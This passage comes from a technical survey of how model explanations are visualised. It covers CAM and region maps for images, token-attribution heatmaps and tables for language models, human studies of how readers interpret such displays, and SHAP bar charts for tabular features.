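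Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, built a network that exposes the spread and a separate fault in Grad-CAM. The network's last grid is 14 by 14 cells, and they permanently cut the connections from the lower nine rows to the rest of the network. Cells in the upper five rows still respond to pixels some way below them, so only the bottom 54 rows of pixels, 24% of the image, cannot influence the output. The right class was among the network's top five predictions for 87.0% of test photographs, compared with 90.4% for the same network without the cut.

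They then made 100 composite pictures, each with one animal in the visible part and another of the same kind in the invisible strip. Grad-CAM highlighted the strip anyway. The norm of the map within the strip (the square root of the sum of its squared values) averaged 22.7% of the norm of the whole map. An even map would give 49%, so Grad-CAM favoured the visible part, but the figure should have been zero. The error arises because Grad-CAM gives each channel one weight for the whole image. If a channel that detects fur helps the class at the top of the picture, fur at the bottom gets the same weight.

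HiResCAM, a variant that multiplies each activation by its own gradient, scored zero on the strip. But its maps were blank over the lower 61% of the image, because the disconnected cells cover that much area once software enlarges the grid. More than a third of the image was visible to the network but blank in the map. HiResCAM's values for the grid cells were correct, and the error came from placing each cell over its own square of the photograph.

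Several methods aim for finer maps, but the source of the extra detail matters. Jalwana and colleagues warn that sharpening a map with outside information can make it fail checks of whether it depends on the model. They get the detail from the model instead, by feeding it enlarged copies of the photograph, up to about 1,000 pixels on each side, which would give ResNet a grid of about 31 by 31. They discard copies that change the predicted label and average the activations and gradients from the rest. They report up to 27.5% fewer errors on a test of whether the map's strongest point falls on the object.

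That warning applies to methods designed to trace objects. *F-CAM* (2021) trains a decoder to enlarge the map, because plain interpolation ignores colour and texture and so produces boundaries that do not fit the object. This suits someone who wants to locate birds in photographs, but a boundary around the whole bird may mislead someone who wants to know what the classifier used, since the classifier may have needed only the head. *FeatUp* (2024) instead enlarges the model's features, from 14 by 14 to 224 by 224, before computing the map, because coarse maps cannot resolve small objects.

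Selvaraju and colleagues add detail to the coarse Grad-CAM map by enlarging it and multiplying it by a map from guided backpropagation, a method they call Guided Grad-CAM. The product for "tiger cat" shows stripes and pointed ears. But they also show that guided backpropagation produces nearly the same map for "cat" as for "dog". The differences between classes in the product therefore come from the coarse Grad-CAM map, and the sharp stripes alone are not evidence that the model used stripes to choose "tiger cat".

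### Patches and regions

A vision transformer usually divides an image into square patches 16 pixels wide, so a 224-by-224-pixel image gives a grid of 14 by 14. Colouring each patch by its attention weight, which sets how much one token draws on another, produces an attention map. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025), in *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, consider these maps partial and insufficient cues. One reason is that every layer mixes information between patches, so by the later layers the token at a given position no longer represents only that part of the image.

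The Hindered Transformer is a network in which patch tokens do not exchange information through attention. A separate classification token collects a contribution from every patch at every layer, and the class logit is the sum of these contributions. The map therefore adds up to the logit, with constant terms shared equally among the patches. Some mixing remains, because the network averages blocks of four tokens in its deeper layers and splits each block's contribution equally. The design reduces accuracy somewhat, and its maps explain only networks built this way, not standard transformers that are already trained.

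Region methods divide the image along its visible edges instead of into squares. *XRAI* (Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2019) first computes integrated gradients with both a black and a white baseline, so that dark and bright pixels can both receive attribution. It then segments the image at six settings, from fine to coarse, which gives many overlapping segments. It ignores segments under 20 pixels and widens the others by 5 pixels so that each includes its own edges. Starting with an empty mask, it repeatedly adds the segment with the most attribution per unit of area, and the order in which segments are added ranks the regions. For example, a segment of 200 pixels with a total attribution of 4 is added before one of 1,000 pixels with a total of 10.

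Adding up the attributions in a region makes sense because integrated gradients satisfies completeness. Kapishnikov and colleagues describe a photograph of a cat and a dog. The cat raises the probability of "cat" from near 0 to 1, and the dog lowers it to 0.6, so the attributions for the dog's pixels should sum to −0.4 even if many of them are positive. Sums can also be more reliable than the attributions of single pixels. In a toy function of two pixels, where a small change to either one ruined the score, integrated gradients sometimes gave one pixel zero attribution, but the sum for both was always correct.

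Kapishnikov and colleagues also observed that Grad-CAM tends to highlight the space between two objects, while XRAI can mark both. They compared the methods by blurring a photograph, restoring the regions that each map ranked highest and measuring how quickly the class probability recovered. XRAI scored 0.749 and Grad-CAM 0.760 with ResNet-50, and they scored 0.720 and 0.703 with Inception. Plain integrated gradients with the same two baselines scored 0.575 and 0.601. Grouping pixels therefore helped considerably, though the test may favour connected regions because they are easier to recognise than scattered pixels. XRAI matched the shapes of objects better than Grad-CAM, scoring 0.786 against 0.715 on a scale from 0 to 1, but this brought little advantage in finding what the network needed.

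The borders in an XRAI map come from the photograph's colours, so they don't show where the model's evidence stops. *Predicting and Explaining Mobile UI Tappability with Vision Modeling and Saliency Analysis* (2022), which used XRAI on a model that predicts whether people will see a screen element as tappable, warns that regions may leave out important details. It adds that XRAI's values cannot be compared between images and that people need practice to read the maps. For example, XRAI may highlight text beside a button because the text influences the prediction for the button, and a reader could easily conclude that the text itself is tappable.

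### Smoothing over noisy copies

Maps of raw gradients look grainy. SmoothGrad reduces the grain by adding random noise to the image, computing the gradient map $M_c$ for class $c$, repeating this $n$ times and averaging:

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} M_c(x + \varepsilon_i), \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2).$$

SmoothGrad averages each pixel's gradient over many noisy copies of the image, whereas blurring the map averages neighbouring pixels. Suppose one pixel has gradients of 0.9, −0.7, 0.5, −0.6 and 0.4 in five noisy copies, and another has 0.4, 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.7. In a map of the first copy alone, the first pixel is more than twice as bright as the second. After averaging, their values are 0.1 and 0.5, so the second is five times as bright as the first.

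The argument for averaging is that gradients can change sharply between images that look identical to a person, so the gradient at a single image means little. *SmoothGrad* recommends noise with a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and reports little change in the maps beyond 50 noisy copies. It evaluates the maps by eye, partly by whether the highlights fall on the object. That test cannot distinguish noise from evidence, because a network might use pixels scattered over the background. The paper acknowledges that nobody can know in advance whether the grain in a map reflects how the network classifies.

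Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, offer evidence that much of the grain comes from the network. They measure a map's average spatial frequency, which is high for fine grain and low for smooth blobs. On this measure, the raw gradient of a convolutional network with ReLU units scored 0.390 and SmoothGrad scored 0.286. When they trained the same design with a rounded version of ReLU that has no sharp corner, the raw gradient scored 0.202 and SmoothGrad 0.196, so averaging had little left to smooth. The grain in the first network's map therefore largely reflected real sharp bends in the function the network computes, which SmoothGrad had hidden.

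The bends may not have mattered to the prediction. Mehrpanah and colleagues treat any change in average frequency from the raw gradient as a loss of faithfulness, so the raw gradient gets a perfect score by definition. But the raw gradient can miss contributions entirely, as it does where a function is flat. Their measure captures how much fine detail a method removes, not how much of that detail mattered to the prediction. Anyone making a map can show the raw and smoothed versions together, and can check a suspicious speck by changing those pixels in the photograph and running the model again.

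### Cleaning the map and drawing outlines

Morphological operations change the shapes in a map after the attribution method has finished. Sundararajan and colleagues use two of them to make features clearer. Closing fills small holes, and opening removes small stray marks. On a map that marks each pixel as on or off, opening with a 3 by 3 pixel square keeps a marked pixel only if the square can cover it while staying entirely within the marked area, so lone pixels and lines two pixels wide disappear. Closing applies the same rule to the unmarked area, so it fills any gap too small to hold the square.

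These operations do not depend on the model. Opening can remove stray marks caused by an unstable gradient, but it can also remove a mark that comes from a tiny lesion in a retinal photograph. A model that recognises a texture may also produce scattered small marks, and cleaning the map would then hide how the model works. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that a model may rely on such textures and advise making cleaning a separate control that users can turn off.

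Outlines are drawn from a mask that has 1 for every pixel with an attribution above zero and 0 for the rest. The weakest attributions must be set to zero first, or nearly every pixel will be included and the regions will merge. Neighbouring pixels in the mask form connected regions, which are ranked by total attribution, and only the borders of the top few are drawn. The photograph stays visible inside the borders, but readers can no longer see which region mattered most or how attribution varies within one. Printing each region's share of the total attribution beside its outline would show which region mattered most.

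### What five ophthalmologists preferred

Sundararajan and colleagues tested these displays with five board-certified ophthalmologists and a model that grades diabetic eye disease. Each image went to two of the five doctors. Each doctor first graded the photograph without a map, then saw two displays of the same attributions side by side, in random order, and chose the one that better supported the assessment. Doctors could also give reasons, for example that a display missed important features or highlighted irrelevant ones.

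The doctors compared two maps for each of 87 images, a naive map scaled linearly without clipping and a map clipped at the 30th and 95th percentiles. They preferred the naive map about two to one. The naive map missed important features more often, which explained most of the cases where they chose the clipped map. But the clipped map more often highlighted features they considered irrelevant. Once a map showed the essential features, the doctors did not value seeing more. Sundararajan and colleagues concluded that their clipping had probably been too aggressive.

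In a second experiment, doctors chose between the clipped map and outlines made from it for 51 images. They preferred the outlines about two to one, although the outlines missed features more often, probably because the cleaning step had removed small ones. Doctors cited missed features in 31 of the 36 judgements against the outlines.

Nobody compared the naive map with the outlines directly, so the results do not show which one doctors would prefer. The outlined version both cleaned the map and drew borders, so the results also cannot separate the effects of these two changes. The published error bars treat every judgement as independent, but only five people made all the judgements, so the true uncertainty is larger.

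The experiment measured the doctors' preferences, though Sundararajan and colleagues say that diagnostic accuracy would have been a better test. The doctors had already graded each photograph, so they could easily favour the display that agreed with them. A feature they called irrelevant may still have influenced the model, as the notch in the retinal photographs probably did. The clipped map may be better for a developer looking for such features. Sundararajan and colleagues also suggest a slider for clipping, which would let each reader choose between missing features and seeing too many.

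### Masks, contours and heatmaps

Zhao and colleagues compared three ways of drawing the same Grad-CAM maps: a mask, a set of five contours and a heatmap. Each of their 90 participants, most without a background in AI, saw only one kind of display, with 30 people per kind. In each of 60 trials, a participant saw one photograph with an outlined object and nine versions of a map, drawn with different thresholds. Acceptance was the number of versions, from 0 to 9, that the participant selected as faithful to the object.

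The researchers chose maps that fitted their objects badly, because people would agree about a good fit however the map was displayed. A third of the maps overestimated the object. They covered at least 75% of it, but at most 25% of the highlighted area was on the object. Another third underestimated the object, lying mostly within it but covering at most 25% of it. The rest partly overlapped the object.

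Participants accepted an average of 3.59 versions of the overestimating maps and 2.41 of the underestimating ones. They were most lenient with contours and heatmaps, accepting an average of 4.24 and 3.90 versions of the overestimating maps, compared with 2.63 for masks. An enlarged Grad-CAM blob often spreads beyond the object, and viewers this lenient can easily overlook the excess. The ophthalmologists, by contrast, disliked irrelevant highlights, perhaps because they were judging support for a diagnosis, while Zhao's participants only had to check whether the map covered an object.

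The type of display had no significant effect on acceptance by itself, but it changed how much acceptance rose as the map fit the object better. Zhao and colleagues measured fit as the area shared by the map and the object divided by the total area they cover. For each rise of 0.1 in this measure, participants accepted about 0.85 more contour versions, 0.80 more heatmaps and 0.44 more masks. One participant accepted six heatmaps of the polar bear photograph, while another accepted only three masks of it, apparently because the masks cut the bear in two where the heatmaps showed dim areas linking its upper and lower body. Contours and heatmaps did not differ significantly in acceptance, but participants rated contours as more mentally demanding (5.6 against 4.97).

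The comparison between displays is imperfect because the nine masks differed in one threshold, while the nine heatmaps differed in both a lower and an upper limit. The same count therefore means something slightly different for each display. Within heatmaps, the lower limit mattered most. Raising it shrinks the highlighted area, so a designer could make an overestimating map look well aligned by hiding its weaker parts.

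In this study, "faithful" also meant faithful to the object rather than the model. If a classifier recognises boats by the water around them, an accurate map highlights the water, and participants following the instructions should reject it. The results therefore show only how displays affect judgements of location, and only for Grad-CAM maps. The larger 2025 study by Labarta and colleagues varied the colours of heatmaps but did not test masks or contours, so it cannot confirm Zhao's comparison.

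### What a caption must state

A reader cannot recover most of these choices from the picture. The caption should give:

- **The class and the score.** It should name the class and say whether the map explains a logit, a probability or a difference between logits, with its value. Where the prediction concerns one element of the picture, as with the buttons on a phone screen, it should name that element.
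- **The sign.** It should say which colour marks evidence for the class and which marks evidence against it, or that the map shows only magnitudes or only positive values.
- **The scale.** It should give the values at both ends of the colour bar and say whether other images in the figure share them.
- **The clipping.** It should give the thresholds and say whether a percentage refers to pixels or to total attribution.
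- **The processing.** It should name the method and any baseline, the size of the grid before enlargement, and any smoothing, cleaning or selection of regions.

For a Grad-CAM overlay, an adequate caption might read: "Grad-CAM for the 'goldfinch' logit (11.2), last convolutional layer. Only positive values are shown. Colours run from 0 to 3.4, the maximum for this image, without clipping. The 7 × 7 grid is enlarged by bilinear interpolation." For a pixel map, it might read: "Integrated gradients for the probability of 'goldfinch' (0.93), black baseline. Red pixels raised the probability and blue pixels lowered it. Colours run from −0.002 to 0.002 in all four images, with the top 1% of pixels by magnitude clipped. The maps are not smoothed or cleaned."

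## Showing the importance of words and tokens

The standard display for text puts a coloured background behind each word, with stronger colours for larger attributions. Readers see the words and attributions together, and a pale background leaves the words legible, whereas an overlay can hide part of a photograph. As with pixels, signed attributions need a diverging colour scale centred on zero, and passages that readers will compare need a shared range. The maker of a text figure must also decide which tokens to show, how to rejoin split words and, for a model that writes text, which part of the output to explain.

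### Sign, range and special tokens

Dropping the sign can be as misleading for text as for images. In *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models*, Miglani, Yang and colleagues (2023) gave a model a prompt containing labelled example reviews and asked whether an enthusiastic film review was positive or negative. They computed Shapley values for each example's effect on the answer "Positive", using a prompt without examples as the baseline. All the values were negative. The largest in magnitude, −0.28, was for "I loved it, it was an amazing story!", which the prompt labelled positive. A display of magnitudes would give that example the darkest background, and readers would take it for the main reason for the answer, although it made the answer less likely.

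Some methods have no meaningful sign to show. A gradient method returns one number for each entry in a token's embedding, and software must reduce these to one number per token. If the gradients for a two-number embedding are 3 and −4 and the embedding is (2, 1), gradient times input gives 6 − 4 = 2, though other values could give a negative result. The L2 norm of the gradient, the square root of the sum of its squares, gives 5 and is never negative. It measures how sensitive the output is to the token, not whether the token raised or lowered the output. *Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience* (Tenney, Mullins and colleagues, 2024) describes Sequence Salience, a module of Google's Learning Interpretability Tool. The module offers both measures, so a caption should state which one the colours show.

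Attributions can also go to special tokens that the user never typed, such as markers for the start of a text or the end of a turn in a chat. Suppose integrated gradients gives +1.2 to a start marker, −0.4 to "terrible" and −0.1 to "plot". If the marker is hidden but still included in the colour range, "terrible" appears at only a third of full strength. Rescaling the colours without the marker shows "terrible" at full strength, but the visible attributions sum to −0.5 even though the output rose by 0.7 from the baseline. Printing the hidden tokens' total attribution beside the text accounts for the difference. Another option is to use the same markers in the baseline as in the input, which gives them zero attribution under integrated gradients.

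### Merging word pieces

Readers think in words, but tokenizers often split words into pieces. For example, "unbelievable" might have attributions of +0.30 for "un", −0.05 for "believ" and +0.15 for "able".

| Rule | Attribution for "unbelievable" |
|---|---|
| Sum | +0.40 |
| Average | +0.13 |
| Maximum | +0.30 |

If the same sentence contains "good" as a single token with an attribution of +0.35, summing makes "unbelievable" look more important than "good", while averaging or taking the maximum makes it look less important. As with colour channels, the sum suits methods that satisfy completeness, and the maximum can hide strong evidence against the output. Averaging makes a word paler when the tokenizer splits it into more pieces.

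Because gradient norms are never negative, summing them favours words with many pieces. The result also depends on whether the pieces are added before or after taking the norm. If two pieces have gradients of (3, 0) and (−3, 0), adding them first gives 0, while taking the norms first gives 6. *Inseq* (Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues, 2023) presents a library for explaining models that generate text, and its example merges the word pieces before the embedding numbers.

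The maker of a visualisation can treat a word or phrase as one feature from the start instead of merging attributions afterwards. Miglani and colleagues recommend this for methods that replace parts of the input. Replacing only "Palm" in "Palm Coast", a city in Florida, would probably produce the name of a city that does not exist, and the model's response to it would show little about how it treats the real one. The two approaches can also give different numbers. If a model outputs 1 only when both words are present, removing either word lowers the output by 1, so the separate attributions sum to 2, but removing both together also lowers the output by 1, so the phrase as a whole gets an attribution of 1.

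### Tables for generated text

A language model writes one token at a time, and each new token depends on the prompt and on everything the model has written so far. Every output token therefore has its own attributions. For a prompt of $n$ tokens and an output of $m$, there are

$$nm + \frac{m(m-1)}{2}$$

of them, which comes to 24,950 for a prompt of 200 tokens and an answer of 100. The attributions between output tokens form a triangle, because no token can depend on a later one.

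Inseq shows these attributions as coloured tables with a number in each cell. In an example from Sarti and colleagues, a translation model turned "The teacher loses her job" into the Dutch "De leraar verliest zijn baan". It wrongly wrote *zijn* ("his") instead of *haar* ("her"). The columns below show the attributions for the three middle words of the Dutch sentence.

| | leraar | verliest | zijn |
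|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| teacher | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| loses | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| her | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| job | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| De | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| leraar | | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| verliest | | | 0.18 |

In the column for *zijn*, the English "her" has the highest value, even though the model got the gender wrong. A high attribution shows that a word influenced the output, but the model may still have used it incorrectly. The Dutch words already written account for 0.37 of the column's 0.81, so a figure that coloured only the English sentence would leave out almost half of the attribution. These words include *leraar* (male teacher), which has four times the attribution of "teacher". Sarti and colleagues suspected that the model favours masculine forms. When they replaced *leraar* with the gender-neutral *leerkracht*, the probability of *haar* rose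 by 0.20. This is stronger evidence for their suspicion than the attributions are.

Captum's tables run the other way, with the prompt along the top and the output down the side, so the attributions for one output word form a row. In another example, Miglani and colleagues used a prompt about Dave, a lawyer in Palm Coast, and explained the continuation "playing golf, hiking, and cooking". Captum measures an output by its log probability, so a score of +1.08 means the feature multiplied the probability by about 2.9 relative to the baseline. "Palm Coast" scored +1.08 for golfing, −0.88 for hiking and −0.27 for cooking. These scores sum to −0.07, so "Palm Coast" would be almost white if a single highlighted prompt covered all three hobbies. Yet it affected both golfing and hiking more than any other feature in the table did.

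### Selecting part of the output

A large table is hard to read, and the reader usually wants to know about one part of the output. When the user clicks on a word or sentence in the output, Sequence Salience recolours all the text before it. The user can also adjust the intensity of the colours to single out the strongest segments or to make attributions spread thinly over the text easier to see.

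Tenney and colleagues illustrate this with a model that recommended Quiche Lorraine to someone who cannot eat eggs. When the developer selected the recommendation, the tool strongly highlighted a line of analysis from an example in the prompt. The line noted that onion soup contains onions, which the customer in the example disliked. The next line recommended the soup anyway, probably because of a copying error. The tool had highlighted the line before the mistake, so the developer still had to read the surrounding text to find it.

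Tenney and colleagues acknowledge that most methods of this kind do not predict how a model will respond to a change in its input. Their tool therefore lets the user edit the prompt and run the model again. In an arithmetic problem, removing some annotations from the prompt concentrated the highlights on the numbers the model needed, but the model still got the answer wrong.

### Why this token and not another

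An ordinary heatmap for an output token mixes evidence for that token with evidence for any token that would fit in the same place. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, observe that gradient times input usually gives the highest value to the token just before the prediction. A contrastive display instead explains the difference between the scores of two possible outputs.

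Consider a model that continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" instead of "is". The attributions might be as follows:

| Input word | For "are" | For "is" | For "are" minus "is" |
|---|---|---|---|
| keys | +0.6 | +0.1 | +0.5 |
| cabinet | +0.9 | +1.1 | −0.2 |

A heatmap for "are" would show "cabinet" as the darkest word, perhaps because a verb often follows a noun. The contrastive column shows that "keys" favoured the plural and "cabinet" slightly favoured the singular. The colours need two labels, such as "favours *are*" and "favours *is*", because readers can't tell from "positive" and "negative" what was compared.

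Subtracting the two columns works for gradient times input and integrated gradients because the attributions for a difference between two scores equal the difference between their attributions. It does not work for norms. Inseq can subtract one attribution table from another, and Sarti and colleagues do this for Turkish sentences whose pronoun, *o*, can mean "he" or "she". For "O bir teknisyen" ("he/she is a technician"), subtracting the table for "She" from the table for "He" gives the occupation −0.184. Because the tables contain norms, the negative value means that the occupation mattered less for "He" than for "She". It does not show that the occupation was evidence against "He".

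Sarti and colleagues repeated the comparison for 49 occupations and checked it against the share of women in each job in the United States. The difference in probability between the two pronouns correlated with that share, with a rank correlation of −0.44. The correlations for the attributions of the occupation words ranged from −0.01 to 0.17, depending on the method, and none was significant. They regard the result as support for contrastive methods, but the support comes from the model's probabilities, since the attributions that would colour the occupation words did not reveal the bias.

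Sequence Salience uses "contrastive" differently, to mean that the tool shows what would lead the model to write an alternative output that the user supplies. This helps developers see which parts of a prompt to strengthen, but some of the highlighted words may favour the actual output just as much.

### Long prompts and reasoning traces

Few readers can interpret a prompt of several pages in which single tokens are coloured. Sequence Salience can group tokens into words, sentences, lines or paragraphs, and it adds up the scores in each group, which favours long groups. A paragraph of 100 tokens with 0.01 each gets 1.0, while a sentence of four tokens with 0.15 each gets 0.6, although its tokens matter far more individually. The sum shows which passage contributed most in total, and the average shows where the evidence is densest. Printing each group's length beside its score lets readers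 convert between the two.

Grouping can also save computation. In *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024) score large units first and then smaller ones. In a text of 60 sentences with 20 words each, scoring every sentence and then the words of the top three takes 120 scores instead of 1,200. However, strong evidence for and against the output can cancel out within a sentence, leaving it with a score near zero, so the method skips its words.

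Reasoning models write a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) argue for analysing these traces sentence by sentence. Several of their methods indicate that a few sentences have an outsized influence on the rest of the reasoning, typically those in which the model makes a plan or goes back on an earlier step. A reader who sees only direct influences on the final answer could miss such a sentence, because much of its influence may pass through later steps. The paper has an accompanying online tool for viewing the results.

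*Tracing the Evidence* (2026) tackles this problem for models that read both images and text. Its method, VTRACE, computes attributions between all pairs of tokens and then adds up the direct and indirect paths from the input to the answer. A simple version of the idea multiplies the attributions along each path. If an image contributes 0.1 to the answer directly and 0.6 to a reasoning step that contributes 0.8 to the answer, its total is 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.58. When the matrix $A$ holds all the direct attributions, the totals are

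$$A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The series ends after finitely many terms because influence only runs forward through the text. A heatmap of direct attributions would show the image at 0.1 and make the model look as if it had hardly used the picture. The paper also finds that rankings of image and text tokens together place visual evidence too low, and VTRACE adjusts the scores to make the two comparable. Without such an adjustment, a shared colour scale would make the image look unimportant. Graphs of features inside the model, which a later section covers, break these paths into smaller steps.

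### Attention heatmaps

A heatmap of attention weights can use the same tokens, table and colours as an attribution heatmap, but it answers another question. In each layer of a transformer, several components called attention heads pass information between tokens. For token $i$, a head computes

$$z_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j.$$

Here $v_j$ is a vector of information from token $j$, and $\alpha_{ij}$ is its attention weight. The weights are never negative, and for each $i$ they sum to 1. An attention heatmap shows the weights but leaves out the vectors and everything later layers do with the result.

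A token with a large weight can therefore contribute little. Suppose a head gives one token a weight of 0.7 and another 0.3. If their vectors, at full weight, would change the output's score by +0.1 and −2, their contributions are +0.07 and −0.6. The heatmap makes the first token more than twice as dark as the second, although the second had over eight times the effect, in the opposite direction. Since the weights must sum to 1, some tokens also look important even when the head has no effect on the output.

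Attention weights also do not depend on which output the reader asks about. After "The keys to the cabinet", the weights are the same whether the reader asks about "are" or "is", so the heatmap cannot explain the choice between them. Inseq lists attention weights among its attribution methods, and a user can easily swap them in without changing how the figure looks. Attention weights are useful for showing where a head takes its information from, and in some translation models they show which source word matches which translated word. The caption should call them attention weights and give either the layer and head or the averaging method.

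### How people read highlighted words

In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) tested whether readers interpret coloured words as intended. They showed 50 crowdworkers 150 short sentences from English reviews and told them that a model was classifying the sentiment. Each word had a background colour between white and red. Participants rated how important one word in each sentence had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7.

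The researchers assigned the colours at random, so word length had no connection with the displayed importance, and any effect of length on the ratings came from the reader. In a real heatmap, longer words might matter more to the model, and higher ratings for them would then be correct. The researchers also used a font in which every letter has the same width, which made the coloured area proportional to the length of the word.

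They analysed 7,442 ratings with a statistical model that fits a separate curve for each factor and allows for people who generally give high or low ratings. Colour had by far the largest effect, but other factors mattered too:

- **Word length.** Ratings rose with length up to about eight letters and then fell.
- **Sentence length.** The same colour got lower ratings in longer sentences. Schuff and colleagues suggest that readers who see more colours expect a wider range and hold back their highest ratings.
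- **Repeated exposure.** Ratings rose throughout the 150 sentences, perhaps because participants began cautiously to leave room for stronger colours.

The test statistic $F$ was 729 for colour, 4.2 for word length, 2.1 for exposure and 1.8 for sentence length, all with $p$ at or below 0.0001. $F$ indicates how clearly an effect stands out from the noise, not its size in rating points. Schuff and colleagues report the sizes of the last three effects as curves rather than as single numbers.

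Participants also judged each word's colour against the other colours and their own opinions. One rated the word "Best", shaded light pink, only 2 because other words in the sentence were darker. Another, unsure why punctuation would matter to the model, rated a red full stop 3. Words with strong positive or negative meanings got higher ratings than their colours justified, which suggests that participants were partly rating how important they themselves found the words.

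The researchers repeated the experiment in German with 25 participants, who rated words for a fact-checking model. All three effects appeared again, though exposure stopped raising the ratings after about half the sentences, and word length stopped mattering at around 15 letters. A capital first letter raised ratings by about a quarter of a point (0.41 on the statistical model's internal scale, where one rating point spans about 1.7 on average). Full capitals added about 1.1 points, but with wide uncertainty.

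A third experiment used attributions from integrated gradients for an English sentiment model. Its 60 participants saw 50 sentences in each of three displays, as words in ordinary colours, words in corrected colours, and bar charts. With the ordinary colours, word length still affected the ratings, but sentence length and exposure had no significant effect.

For the corrected colours, Schuff and colleagues used their statistical model from the first experiment to predict how important a word would seem. They compared this with the prediction for the same colour in a neutral context:

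$$b = u(s, x) - u(s, x_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $u$ is the predicted importance, $s$ the strength of the colour, $x$ the properties of the word and sentence, and $x_{\text{ref}}$ those of the neutral context. If $b$ is positive, readers are likely to overestimate the word, so the program makes its colour paler. If $b$ is negative, the program makes it stronger. The program repeats this for each word in turn, because changing one colour alters how the others rank.

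The corrected colours replaced the effect of word length with a different distortion that was just as large. This may be because the neutral context assumed a word of 24.6 letters, although the researchers had removed words of 20 letters or more before fitting the model. The effect of exposure disappeared with the corrected colours, but it had not been significant with the ordinary colours in this experiment either, so this is weak evidence that the correction worked. Corrected colours are also no longer proportional to the attributions, and two words with the same attribution can look different.

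The bar charts placed a bar of the same width above every word, on a fixed range from 0 to 1. With these charts, the effect of word length disappeared. Overall ratings were about 0.4 points lower than with ordinary colours, while the corrected colours raised them by about 0.7. With both alternatives, people still tended to rate a word by its rank within the sentence, although the researchers had expected the fixed range of the bars to help.

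### The influence of neighbouring words

Readers also group words into phrases, so the colour of "New" could affect how they judge "York". Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, using 150 English sentences from Wikipedia and a model that supposedly checked facts. They analysed ratings from 64 people who saw random colours and 36 who saw SHAP values from a real model. They counted two neighbouring words as a phrase if the words were grammatically connected and occurred together unusually often.

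When words were coloured at random, people rated a medium-coloured word closer to the importance of its left neighbour if the two formed a phrase. A dark "New" would therefore make a medium "York" seem more important. Neighbours outside the phrase, on either side, had the opposite effect, so a word seemed less important next to a darker one.

The replication with SHAP values was only partial. The left neighbour had no significant effect, whether or not it belonged to the phrase ($p$ = 0.49 and 0.37). Only the right neighbour within a phrase had a significant effect ($p$ = 0.01), and it had shown none with random colours ($p$ = 0.58). Jacovi and colleagues suggest that the results differ because SHAP values in a sentence depend on each other, unlike random ones, but the second group was also smaller. In the random condition, two of the three significant results had $p$-values of 0.038 and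 0.049, which would not be significant after a strict correction for testing four effects. Neighbours probably influence readers, but the evidence does not show which ones do or in which direction.

The two studies agree better on word length:

| Experiment | Participants | Colours | Word length | Sentence length | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schuff and colleagues, English | 50 | Random | Yes | Yes | Yes |
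| Schuff and colleagues, German | 25 | Random | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Schuff and colleagues, English | 60 | Integrated gradients | Yes | No | No |
| Jacovi and colleagues, English | 64 | Random | Yes | No | Yes |
| Jacovi and colleagues, English | 36 | SHAP | Yes | No | Yes |

"Yes" marks a significant effect with ordinary coloured backgrounds. Tenney and colleagues recognised that long segments would look too important in Sequence Salience, but judged from a few examples of use that this was not a major problem. Word length had a consistent effect in five experiments, which is better evidence than those examples. The problem may be worse for sentences and paragraphs, because their coloured areas differ in size much more than those of single words. But all the participants were laypeople rating single words, so the results may not apply to developers reading whole paragraphs.

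### Does text avoid the problems of images?

Sundararajan and colleagues left text out of their 2019 study of image displays. They argued that the attributions for a paragraph can be reported directly, as one number per word, without a visualisation, so the problems of image figures do not arise.

They were right about some of those problems. Words have clear boundaries, so there is no need to enlarge a coarse grid and risk spreading the colour onto a neighbour. There is also room to print a number for each word in a ten-word sentence, but not for each pixel in a million-pixel photograph. None of the five experiments showed readers printed numbers, so they do not refute the claim if it concerns only numbers. But most text figures use colour, and the claim fails for colour because readers gave different ratings to words with the same colour.

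Printed numbers still depend on choices made before the display. "Unbelievable" gets 0.40, 0.13 or 0.30 depending on how the maker merges the scores of its pieces, and a reader cannot tell from the result which rule was used. The claim also assumes a model with a single output, such as the sentiment classifier that Sundararajan and colleagues had in mind. For a generated answer of 100 tokens, one number per word of the prompt is already a summary, and in the example of the lawyer's hobbies that summary hid the effect of "Palm Coast".

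A figure of a single sentence can show each word's value as a number above a bar of fixed width. The fixed width removes the effect of word length, and the number lets readers check small differences. It is unclear whether numbers would also have persuaded the participant who doubted the red full stop, because that participant had seen the colour and discounted it.

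## Bar charts for named features, and their limits for unnamed neurons

Many models make predictions from tables rather than images or text. A bank's model might use an applicant's age, education, occupation and weekly working hours. These features have names but no positions in a picture or sentence, so a bar chart suits them. Each feature gets a row, and the length of its bar shows its attribution. Readers can compare two bars that start from the same line much more exactly than two shades of red. The chart works if the features are few enough to list and readers know what the names mean.

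The Python library SHAP computes the Shapley-based values of the same name and draws them in several kinds of bar chart.

### Three charts of one prediction

Suppose a model estimates whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Its output is in log-odds, the natural logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability. The base value, the model's average output, is −1.0. For one person, education contributes +1.5, age −0.7 and weekly hours +0.4, so the output is

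$$-1.0 + 1.5 - 0.7 + 0.4 = 0.2.$$

A ranked bar chart draws the three contributions from a shared zero line, with the largest magnitude at the top. It is the best chart for comparing features, but it does not show how the contributions add up to the prediction.

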